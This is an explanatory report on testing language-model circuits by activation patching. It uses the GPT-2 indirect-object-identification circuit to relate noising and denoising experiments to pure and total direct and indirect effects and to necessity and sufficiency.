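# Direct and indirect effects, necessity and sufficiency in tests of language model circuits

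## What is a circuit, and how is it tested by ablation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a part of the model, usually a small one, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test the claim, they overwrite some of the model's internal values while it runs and check whether the behaviour is still there. Overwriting a value to remove the information it carries is called ablation. Researchers can ablate the circuit or everything outside it, and they can start from text that elicits the behaviour or from text that does not, so readers learn little about what was tested from the word "ablation" alone.

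### A transformer as a graph

The language models in question are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. At the start it encodes only the token and its position. The model then works through a stack of layers, and in each layer the components read the stream, compute something from it and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

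h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn(h) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP(h′) is the output of its multilayer perceptron. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" vector computed at the current position with "key" vectors computed at that position and the earlier ones, which gives each position a weight. It then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The head "attends to" the positions with large weights. An MLP transforms the stream at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalising the logits gives the model's probabilities for the next token.

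Because every component adds to the residual stream, the input to a component in layer 9 is the sum of the original embedding and one term for each earlier component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, where an edge from A to B stands for the part of B's input that A wrote. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view of the transformer. In this view, every node has an edge from every node before it. Overwriting node A changes what all later components read from it, while overwriting the edge from A to B changes only what B reads from A.

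A circuit, C, is a subgraph of the model, made up of a chosen set of nodes or edges and sometimes restricted to particular token positions. The complement, R, is everything else in the model. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, uses much the same definition. Some researchers use finer units than attention heads and MLPs as nodes, such as directions in the residual stream that correspond to a concept, but the tests follow the same logic.

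A circuit is less separable from the rest of the model than a diagram of it suggests. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream lets information from earlier layers bypass any component and reach later components, whatever an experimenter does to the bypassed one.

### The running case: indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 templates, with random names,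 places and objects, and with the two names in either order.

They scored the model mainly by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities are exponential in the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was 49%, so most of the remainder must go to other words. Success rates depend on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audited the same model on its own set of IOI prompts and reported 79.7% accuracy.

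GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards but remains a common test bed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which compares circuit-finding methods, includes it alongside Llama-3.1 8B and two other newer models. Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied circuit in any language model.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out something like this procedure, and grouped them into seven classes by role.

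| Role | Heads | Where they act in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", attending to "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attending to the first | A signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attending to the word after the first | The same signal, found through the previous token heads' record |
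| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, attending to the second "John" | A change in the name movers' queries that turns their attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attending to "Mary" | A higher logit for the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the last word, attending to "Mary" | A lower logit for the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | At the last word | Name moving, mostly when the regular name movers are missing |

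The counts for duplicate token and induction heads include three "fuzzy" heads, whose attention spreads over more positions than the role requires. Of the eight backup name movers, four behave much like ordinary name movers, but one mainly promotes the subject's name. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Heads are named layer.head, counting from zero, so the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are late in the model, after the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 on which they depend.

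In this case C is a set of heads, each at the positions where it plays its role, and R is every other combination of head and position. In practice the MLPs belong to neither set, because Wang and colleagues never intervened on them when testing the circuit. The MLPs therefore keep computing no matter which set of heads an experimenter ablates. They do contribute to the task, since the model could no longer perform it when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

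### Noising and denoising

Researchers pair each clean prompt, x, with a corrupted prompt, x′, that resembles it but does not elicit the behaviour, so that they can remove the information that matters for the behaviour and leave the rest in place. For IOI, the corrupted prompt usually comes from what Wang and colleagues call the ABC distribution, which keeps the template but uses three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence still needs a name next, but because no name repeats, nothing indicates which name is the answer.

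Other corruptions remove less information. Wang and colleagues overwrote the output of the S-inhibition heads with values from prompts that reversed the position of the repeated name but kept its identity. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they kept the position and randomised the identity, it fell only to 2.45. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on both kinds of information, and position affects the logit difference more. An experiment with only ABC prompts would have removed both kinds at once.

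Given a pair of prompts and a set of components M, noising works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt x′ and save the output of every component in M.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt x. Each time the computation reaches a component in M, discard its output and add the saved corrupted value to the residual stream in its place.
3. Let everything else compute as usual. Components upstream of M come out as in an ordinary clean run. Components downstream of M, unless they belong to M themselves, read an altered stream and recompute their outputs from it.
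4. Read off the logits. The resulting score is Y(x, M(x′)): the output on x with M fixed at its values on x′.

Denoising, or restoring, swaps the prompts. The experimenter saves the outputs of M on the clean prompt, then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing M's outputs with the saved ones. The score is Y(x′, M(x)).

If M is the single name mover 9.9, noising it puts an output computed from Alice, Bob and Charlie into a run about John and Mary. Layers 0 to 8 do not change, nor do the other heads in layer 9, which read the same input as before. The MLP of layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11 recompute, including heads that can do some of the missing work. Denoising 9.9 puts a clean output into a run about Alice, Bob and Charlie. That output already reflects the effect of the S-inhibition heads, because 9.9 computed it in a run where they were steering attention towards "Mary".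 Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a late component can bring back the behaviour even though the earlier components it relies on stay corrupted. They also warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

The term "activation patching" covers both noising and denoising, which makes them easy to confuse. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used it for denoising, with a clean run, a corrupted run and a corrupted run that has one component restored. Three years later, Vaidvanathan and colleagues described noising as the default way to measure how much a component matters.

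Noising is one of several kinds of ablation. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt, and is the same as noising when that prompt is the corrupted one. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and took the averages over ABC prompts built from the same template, so that an ablated head's output still carried information about the sentence's grammar. Averages over IOI prompts would also have kept the information that a name occurs twice, because this is true of every IOI prompt. The choice of ablation affects the scores, sometimes greatly.

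### From a logit difference to a share recovered

A patched run yields a raw logit difference, which means little until one knows what the model scores with no intervention. Zhang and Nanda place it on a scale between the corrupted run and the clean run:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 3.3 in a patched run, using the same two names each time. The share recovered is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, on a scale where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

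The share can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the patched run gave 4.35, the share would be 1.10. This can happen when an experimenter ablates heads that lower the right answer's logit, as the negative name movers do. The zero point also depends on the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda corrupt IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. If the corrupted logit difference is then −4.0, a patched run with no preference between the names scores 0.50. Miller and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, divide the patched value by the clean value without subtracting the corrupted value from either. With the first set of numbers above, that gives 3.3 / 4.0, or about 0.83, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

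Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because it is roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. It is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only predict that some name comes next. However, on a corrupted prompt that favours "John", a patch that only damages the model pulls the two logits together, which raises the score even though the patch has restored nothing.

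### What "the behaviour survived" can mean

Suppose a paper reports 0.80 with the words "we ablated and the behaviour survived". If the experiment noised R on clean prompts, the circuit preserved most of the behaviour while the heads outside it carried no useful information, which counts in the circuit's favour. If it noised C, the model kept most of the behaviour without useful information from the circuit, which counts against the circuit unless other components compensated. A third experiment might restore C on corrupted prompts and also get 0.80. Its result could be described in nearly the same words, although the behaviour was absent at first and restoring C brought most of it back.

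Published tests vary in this way. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known papers and found that no two used the same method. Four ablated the complement on clean prompts, and the other three put clean values into the circuit on corrupted prompts. Both procedures are treated as tests of faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Do they support the same claim about the circuit, and does either show that the model needs it?

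## What do direct, indirect, necessary and sufficient mean in causal analysis?

Epidemiologists often know that a cause changes an outcome and want to know how much of the change passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that defines and estimates the part that does and the part that doesn't. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) imagine a trial in which helping smokers to quit reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The reduction in heart attacks that comes through lower blood pressure is an indirect effect of quitting, and the rest is a direct effect. In a patching experiment, the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the outcome is usually the logit difference, and the mediator M is the set of components the experimenter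 overwrites. M can be a single head, a whole circuit or everything outside the circuit.

### Six effects from four runs

The direct effect is easier to define. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) quotes an American court ruling that the question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Holding the applicant's qualifications constant leaves only the direct influence of race or sex on the decision. The indirect effect can't be isolated this way, because no variable can be held constant to switch off the direct route. Pearl instead leaves the applicant's sex as it is and changes the qualifications to those the applicant would have had as a member of the other sex. Any change in the decision must then come through the qualifications. Denoising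 M on the corrupted prompt does the same in a model, keeping the prompt corrupted but giving M the value it has on the clean prompt.

Robins and Greenland (1992) had already defined "pure" and "total" versions of such effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Each is a difference between two of four scores: the clean run Y(x), the corrupted run Y(x′), the noised run Y(x, M(x′)) and the restored run Y(x′, M(x)).

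The table shows the effects for two invented models. Both score 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. In model A, noising M lowers the clean score to 1.0, and restoring M raises the corrupted score to 1.5. In model B, the noised run scores 3.0 and the restored run 3.5.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x) − Y(x′) | The whole difference between the prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 |
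| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′) | What restoring M alone brings back | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) | What noising M alone destroys | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′) | What survives when M is noised | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) | What is still missing when only M is restored | 2.5 | 0.5 |
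| Interaction (INT) | TIE − PIE | The part of M's effect that depends on the state of the rest | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The relations between the effects follow from adding and subtracting the same score. Inserting the noised run into the total effect gives

TE = [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))] + [Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)] = TIE + PDE

and inserting the restored run gives

TE = [Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x))] + [Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)] = TDE + PIE.

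Both splits go back to Robins and Greenland. Each pairs a total effect with a pure one, so the two pure effects generally do not add up to TE. The gap between them is the interaction. By definition TIE = PIE + INT, and substituting this into the first split gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

This is the decomposition in VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. In terms of the four scores,

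INT = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′).

Subtracting PDE from TDE gives the same expression, so TDE = PDE + INT as well. The interaction arises jointly from M and the rest of the model. TIE includes it in the indirect effect and TDE includes it in the direct effect, and both choices are valid. The choice can greatly change the share of the total effect attributed to M. In model A, that share is 86% by TIE (3.0 / 3.5) and 29% by PIE (1.0 / 3.5).

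A positive interaction means that M contributes more when the rest of the model is also in its clean state. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate, where the output requires both inputs. Restoring one input has no effect while the other stays corrupted, but noising either one disrupts the output. A negative interaction resembles an OR gate, where restoring either input is enough to restore the output, but noising one has no effect while the other stays clean. Models A and B are less extreme versions of the two gates.

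In the extreme case, both pure effects are zero although the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* takes an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins (PDE = 0) and they do nothing without the drug (PIE = 0), so the whole benefit comes from their interaction. A researcher who only restored the mediator would conclude that it was irrelevant, while one who only noised it would conclude that the whole benefit depended on it.

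Swapping x and x′ in the formula for PIE gives Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x), which is −TIE, so noising M is the same operation as denoising M for the opposite change of prompt. Pearl derives relations of this kind and observes that in a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect. In such a system, TIE equals PIE, INT is zero, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Transformers are not linear, so noising and denoising can give different results.

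### What a patient cannot show and a model can

These definitions cause serious difficulty in medicine. The noised score corresponds to giving a patient the treatment while the mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment. A doctor can learn that value only by leaving the patient untreated, and cannot also treat the same patient at the same time. Robins and colleagues call such quantities "cross-world" counterfactuals. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised trial that gives each patient both exposures in turn cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and the mediator interact, randomising a treatment that blocks the mediator does not solve the problem either.

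An experimenter can run a language model on both prompts from the same starting state as many times as needed. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can produce the model's output under any intervention they choose. Epidemiologists have to estimate the equivalent outcomes under disputed assumptions, but here researchers can compute them by running a forward pass with some values overwritten. All four scores are therefore exact for a given pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs introduces ordinary sampling error, but every outcome is observable in principle.

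Pearl also distinguishes these "natural" effects, in which the mediator takes a value that one of the two conditions would produce, from "controlled" direct effects, in which the experimenter picks the value. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is positive if the experimenter fixes aspirin at a working dose. Zero ablation resembles the controlled approach, since it sets M to a value that usually neither prompt produces. The resulting score is not Y(x, M(x′)), so its difference from the clean score is not strictly a TIE.

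### One name for two effects

Pearl called his two quantities the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect (NIE). His NIE holds the input at its reference value and changes only the mediator, so it is the PIE. The 2026 papers on patching instead use NIE for the TIE. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) and *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues) each define the NIE as the result of noising and explain in a footnote that Pearl's version is their PIE. Both cite Pearl for the name in the main text, so a reader who skips the footnotes could easily take the wrong formula from Pearl.

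| Experiment on M | Effect | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | 2026 patching papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore it on the corrupted prompt | Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′) | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | PIE |
| Noise it on the clean prompt | Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) | Total indirect effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | NIE |

From here on, PIE means what restoring M brings back and TIE means what noising M destroys, even where a cited paper uses different names. The labels also depend on which prompt is the reference, x′. In patching, the reference is the corrupted prompt. A study that starts from an ordinary sentence and edits it usually treats the ordinary sentence as the reference.

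### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this second approach in the study that brought mediation analysis into the interpretation of language models. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the 2020 article, they investigated which parts of GPT-2 carry the association between occupations and genders. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned about 22.4% probability to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he".

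The outcome was the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one, here 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. The treatment was an edit to the text, in this case replacing "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues expressed each effect as a proportional change to control for large differences between sentences, and by their calculation the total effect in this example was 92.6. Dividing every score by the same baseline scales all the effects equally, so the decomposition still holds.

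The mediators were neurons in one set of experiments and attention heads in another. To measure the pure direct effect (PDE), Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" and held the mediator at its "nurse" value. To measure the pure indirect effect (PIE), they kept "nurse" and gave the mediator its "man" value. For the attention experiments, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The edit changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each token. A small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the others.

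In the longer article, Vig and colleagues also reported that the total effect was approximately the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which means INT was close to zero. They called this surprising for a nonlinear model.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues later offered an explanation. They proved that, when the output is a smooth function of the residual stream,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the mediator's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the mediator, and H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the output curves between the four runs. If either change is small, or the output is nearly a straight-line function of both, the interaction is small too. Swapping one pronoun alters the activations only a little, so the two effects nearly add up. The total effects were also modest in these sentences. GPT-2 small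 had an average of 0.249 on Winobias, one of the datasets of such sentences, against about 112 on the dataset with sentences like the one about the nurse.

Individual heads can also look nearly additive simply because their indirect effects are small. If a head has both a small PIE and a small TIE, the difference between them must be small, and PDE alone will be close to TE. Near-additivity for individual heads is therefore weak evidence that larger groups of heads behave additively. It also does not mean that PIE and TIE rank the heads in the same order. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small both ways on this task, the rank correlation was only 0.603.

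### A component's direct effect on the logits

In research on circuits, "direct effect" has another, almost opposite meaning. PDE and TDE describe influence that reaches the output without the prompt's change passing through M. A component's direct effect on the logits is what the component itself adds to them, excluding any influence through later components. This influence travels from the prompt through the component to the logits, so in mediation terms it is part of the indirect effect through that component.

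Direct logit attribution is the simplest way to calculate it. Let e be the last token's embedding, and w₁, w₂ and so on the vectors that the components added to the residual stream at that position. If we treat the last layer normalisation as division by a fixed number s, and leave out a constant, the logit difference is

(u_Mary − u_John) · (e + w₁ + w₂ + …) / s

where u_Mary and u_John are the columns of the final matrix that produce the two names' logits. The dot product distributes over the sum, so every component has its own term, (u_Mary − u_John) · wᵢ / s. A large positive term means that the component's write points towards "Mary" and away from "John". The calculation needs one ordinary run and no patching. It credits a component with its whole write, including anything that would have been the same on the corrupted prompt. Subtracting the corrupted write from the clean one first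 gives the part that the change of prompt explains.

Path patching extends the idea from the logits to any pair of components, by overwriting single edges of the model's graph instead of whole nodes. Wang and colleagues used it to find the IOI circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) generalised it to arbitrary sets of paths. To noise the path from a component A to a later component B:

1. Run the model on x and on x′, and save the output of every component in each run.
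2. Take the clean input to B and replace only the term that A wrote. If h is the clean input, the new input is h − A(x) + A(x′).
3. Compute B's output from this altered input. The components between A and B keep their clean outputs, so A's corruption cannot reach B through them.
4. Run the rest of the model with the altered output of B and the clean output of A. Components after B recompute as usual.
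5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

If the receiver is the final matrix instead of a component, the altered stream goes straight to the logits. With s fixed, the change in the logits is exactly the difference between A's logit attributions on the two prompts. Researchers differ in which components they freeze. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so their "direct" paths include routes through MLPs.

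Pearl had described the same construction for causal graphs in general. To measure the effect along a chosen path, one gives each variable new values through the arrows on that path and old values through all other arrows. For example, the path may be X → Z → W → Y in a graph where X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. W then receives the new value of Z but the old value of X, and Y receives the new value of W but the old value of Z. Z and W cannot be held constant, because both must change to carry the effect.

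Heimersheim and Nanda give an example where the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters. Suppose component A affects the output C, and B, which reads from A, also affects C. A may act on C only through B, or it may act directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary component patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching from A to C has an effect only in the second.

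A component's direct effect on the logits can be much larger than its TIE. Suppose noising the path from a head to the logits lowers the logit difference by 3.0. If the experimenter noises the head's whole output, later heads also read the corrupted value and may respond by writing more strongly towards the right name. If this adds 2.5 to the logit difference, the TIE is only 0.5. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers compensate for the name movers in this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured a TIE of 0.14 for the name movers as a group and 0.74 for their backups, which would make the backups look more important. When they pinned randomly chosen downstream components to their clean values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged over the choices, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Pinning some of the downstream components removes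 much of the compensation, but does not completely isolate the direct path.

The reverse also occurs, and for some heads it follows from the architecture alone. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last word. Duplicate token heads write at the second "John", several words earlier, so their direct effect on that prediction is exactly zero. They can affect it only through later heads that move information to the last word. The S-inhibition heads write at the last word, but they act mainly through the name movers. Ranking heads by direct logit attribution would miss the S-inhibition heads, although overwriting their output can reverse the model's preference between the names.

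### Necessary and sufficient

In logic, A is sufficient for B if B holds in every case where A holds, and A is necessary for B if B never holds without A. Both are all-or-nothing claims about every possible case, but patching provides evidence for something weaker. Heimersheim and Nanda write that denoising tests whether activations are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour and noising tests whether they are "necessary to maintain" it, and that neither generally implies the other. *Slaying the Hydra* makes the same assignment in terms of effects, with the PIE measuring sufficiency and the TIE measuring necessity.

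PIE divided by TE gives the share of the difference that M restores, which measures how sufficient M is. TIE divided by TE gives the share that is lost without M, which measures how necessary it is. In model B above, M is 86% sufficient and 29% necessary. Both figures depend on the rest of the model, because PIE measures M's effect while everything upstream and alongside it processes the corrupted prompt, and TIE measures it while the rest of the model processes the clean one. A set of heads with a high PIE is not logically sufficient on its own, because it still needs the embeddings, the MLPs and the final matrix, which all keep working during the test.

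Pearl's book *Causality* (2000) has definitions for causes and outcomes that either happen or do not. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen:

PN = P(Y would be 0 if X were 0, given X = 1 and Y = 1)

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened:

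PS = P(Y would be 1 if X were 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0)

The two definitions start from different situations, just as noising and denoising start from different prompts, and they can give opposite results. *Slaying the Hydra* uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw was not necessary. In a situation where nobody throws and the bottle stands intact, a throw from Suzy would break it, so her throw is sufficient there. If these were the only situations that arose, PN would be 0 and PS would be 1. We would still say that Suzy broke the bottle, and likewise a component that fails a test of necessity may still have caused the model's behavior.

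For a language model, the counterparts of PN and PS can be found by counting prompts. The counterpart of PN is the share of clean prompts the model gets right that it then gets wrong after M is noised. The counterpart of PS is calculated over corrupted prompts where the model does not give the clean answer, and is the share where restoring M produces that answer. These counts are easy to interpret, but they omit the size of the effect. In model A, noising M removes 86% of the difference between the prompts, but the score remains at 1.0 and "Mary" stays ahead of "John", so M would be counted as unnecessary on that prompt.

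The choice of prompts also limits what a test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can identify components that respond to which politician is named, but not components that register that the next word should be a country, because those have the same values on both prompts. Noising them changes nothing, even if the model could not complete either sentence without them.

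## What does each of the four circuit tests measure?

An experimenter can noise or denoise either the circuit, C, or its complement, R, which gives four experiments. Miller and colleagues list them and give each one a "faithfulness target", the result to expect if the circuit is the part of the model that produces the behaviour.

| Experiment | Prompt the model runs on | Values the experimenter inserts | Score | Target |
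|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise C | Clean | Corrupted values in the circuit | Y(x, C(x′)) | Performance destroyed |
| Denoise C | Corrupted | Clean values in the circuit | Y(x′, C(x)) | Performance restored |
| Noise R | Clean | Corrupted values everywhere else | Y(x, R(x′)) | Performance maintained |
| Denoise R | Corrupted | Clean values everywhere else | Y(x′, R(x)) | Performance still absent |

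In the IOI circuit, for example, noising C runs the model on the prompt about John and Mary but gives the circuit's 26 heads the outputs they had on the prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The model should lose its preference for "Mary". Denoising R runs the model on the prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie but gives all the other heads the outputs they had on the prompt about John and Mary. The model should still show no preference for "Mary", a target that Miller and colleagues call "maintain inefficacy".

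If the circuit is right, noise R and denoise C both end with a working model, which is evidence that the circuit is enough for the behaviour. Noise C and denoise R both end with a failing model, which is evidence that the behaviour depends on the circuit. The faithfulness tests in the survey by Miller and colleagues all noise R or denoise C, so they all test whether the circuit is enough.

A single circuit can get a perfect score on one experiment and zero on another with the same target, so the two experiments are not replications of each other.

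### Gross's labels, and where they come from

A compact way to tell the four apart comes from Gross, in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects comments by Jason Gross, an interpretability researcher, on the forum LessWrong. He was replying to a post in which Miller and colleagues summarised their paper. They had written that for several choices in ablation there is often no clearly correct method, and Gross objected that a clear enough question picks out the right one. Their experiments, he suggested, could be sorted by two distinctions from the study of causation: whether an effect is direct or indirect, and whether the claim is about sufficiency or necessity. This gives each experiment a label:

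- noise R: direct effect sufficient
- denoise C: indirect effect sufficient
- noise C: direct effect necessary
- denoise R: indirect effect necessary

Joseph Miller, the paper's first author, replied that this was a "great perspective" and that he and his coauthors should probably have done more to connect ablation with the literature on causality.

Gross gave no derivation, but a short one is available. Treat whichever set the experimenter overwrites as the mediator, M. Rearranging the definitions of the pure effects gives

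noising M: Y(x, M(x′)) = Y(x′) + PDE

denoising M: Y(x′, M(x)) = Y(x′) + PIE

Both lines start from the corrupted score. The score of a noised run exceeds it by the pure direct effect, which is the clean prompt's influence through paths that bypass M. The score of a denoised run exceeds it by the pure indirect effect, which is the clean prompt's influence through M. Substituting C or R for M, with a subscript to show which, gives the four cases.

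| Experiment | Height above the corrupted score | What the target requires | Gross's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise R | PDE_R | Close to the total effect | Direct effect sufficient |
| Denoise C | PIE_C | Close to the total effect | Indirect effect sufficient |
| Noise C | PDE_C | Close to zero | Direct effect necessary |
| Denoise R | PIE_R | Close to zero | Indirect effect necessary |

Tests of direct effects use noising, and tests of indirect effects use denoising. In a sufficiency test, the effect should equal the total effect, while in a necessity test it should be zero.

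The labels for necessity are easy to misread. For example, "direct effect necessary" can be taken to mean that the model needs some direct effect. The noise C test leaves only the influence that bypasses the circuit, and the circuit is necessary to the extent that this influence is absent.

"Direct" and "indirect" are relative to the set that the experimenter overwrites, which is the circuit in two experiments and the complement in the others. These terms can be misread, because Gross describes the indirect effect in denoise C as "mediated by the rest of the model", which suggests that they describe whether the circuit acts on the output directly or through R. Under that reading, an experiment isolates the circuit's direct effect when the experimenter fixes R's values, since R then can't respond to the circuit. Noise R and denoise R would then measure direct effects, while noise C and denoise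 C would include indirect ones. This agrees with Gross's labels for sufficiency but swaps his labels for necessity. All four of his labels follow only from the mediation reading, in which PIE_C is indirect because it passes through C, whatever happens to it afterwards.

The "direct" effect in PDE_R includes indirect paths to the logits that stay inside C, because the components in C still read from one another when R is fixed at its corrupted values. In the IOI circuit, for example, a duplicate token head has no direct effect on the logits, but its signal can reach them through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. These heads all belong to C, so the whole chain counts towards PDE_R.

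The derivation also resolves an apparent conflict with Heimersheim and Nanda, who say that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. Their rule describes the activations that the experimenter overwrites, so when those activations are in R, a claim about R has to be translated into a claim about C. If noising R does not harm the behaviour, R is not necessary to maintain it, which is what it means for the circuit to be sufficient by that test. If denoising R does not restore any of the behaviour, R is not sufficient to restore it, so something in C must be needed. A paper that reports only "we noised, so we tested necessity" therefore omits whether the noised activations were in C or R.

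### What survives and what goes missing

The 2026 papers on patching appear to contradict Gross about noise R, the most common of the four experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define faithfulness as the drop in score when the experimenter noises everything outside the circuit:

F = Y(x) − Y(x, R(x′))

They identify F with the natural indirect effect of R, which this report calls TIE_R. Gross calls the same experiment a direct effect.

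Both are right, because they measure from different starting points. Gross's label refers to the distance up from the corrupted score, which is the PDE, and F is the distance down from the clean score, which is the TIE. If the score is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 3.3 with R noised, the PDE is 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 and the TIE is 4.0 − 3.3 = 0.7. A perfect circuit would have a PDE of 3.5 and a TIE of 0. A lower "faithfulness" is therefore better under the definition used by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, while most papers report a share that should be near 1.

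Denoised runs have two ends as well. What they bring back is PIE, and what is still missing is TDE.

| Experiment | Survives or comes back | Goes missing or stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise R | PDE_R (direct) | TIE_R (indirect) |
| Denoise C | PIE_C (indirect) | TDE_C (direct) |
| Noise C | PDE_C (direct) | TIE_C (indirect) |
| Denoise R | PIE_R (indirect) | TDE_R (direct) |

In every row, measuring from the other end changes "direct" to "indirect" or the reverse. A reader therefore can't tell what a researcher did from the word alone, and needs to know the set, the starting prompt and the end from which the researcher measured.

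*Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, has one metric of each kind. Its faithfulness metric counts what survives when the experimenter noises R, and a metric called "kill" counts what goes missing when the experimenter noises C:

Faithfulness = (Y(x, R(x′)) − Y_all) / (Y(x) − Y_all)

Kill = (Y(x) − Y(x, C(x′))) / (Y(x) − Y_all)

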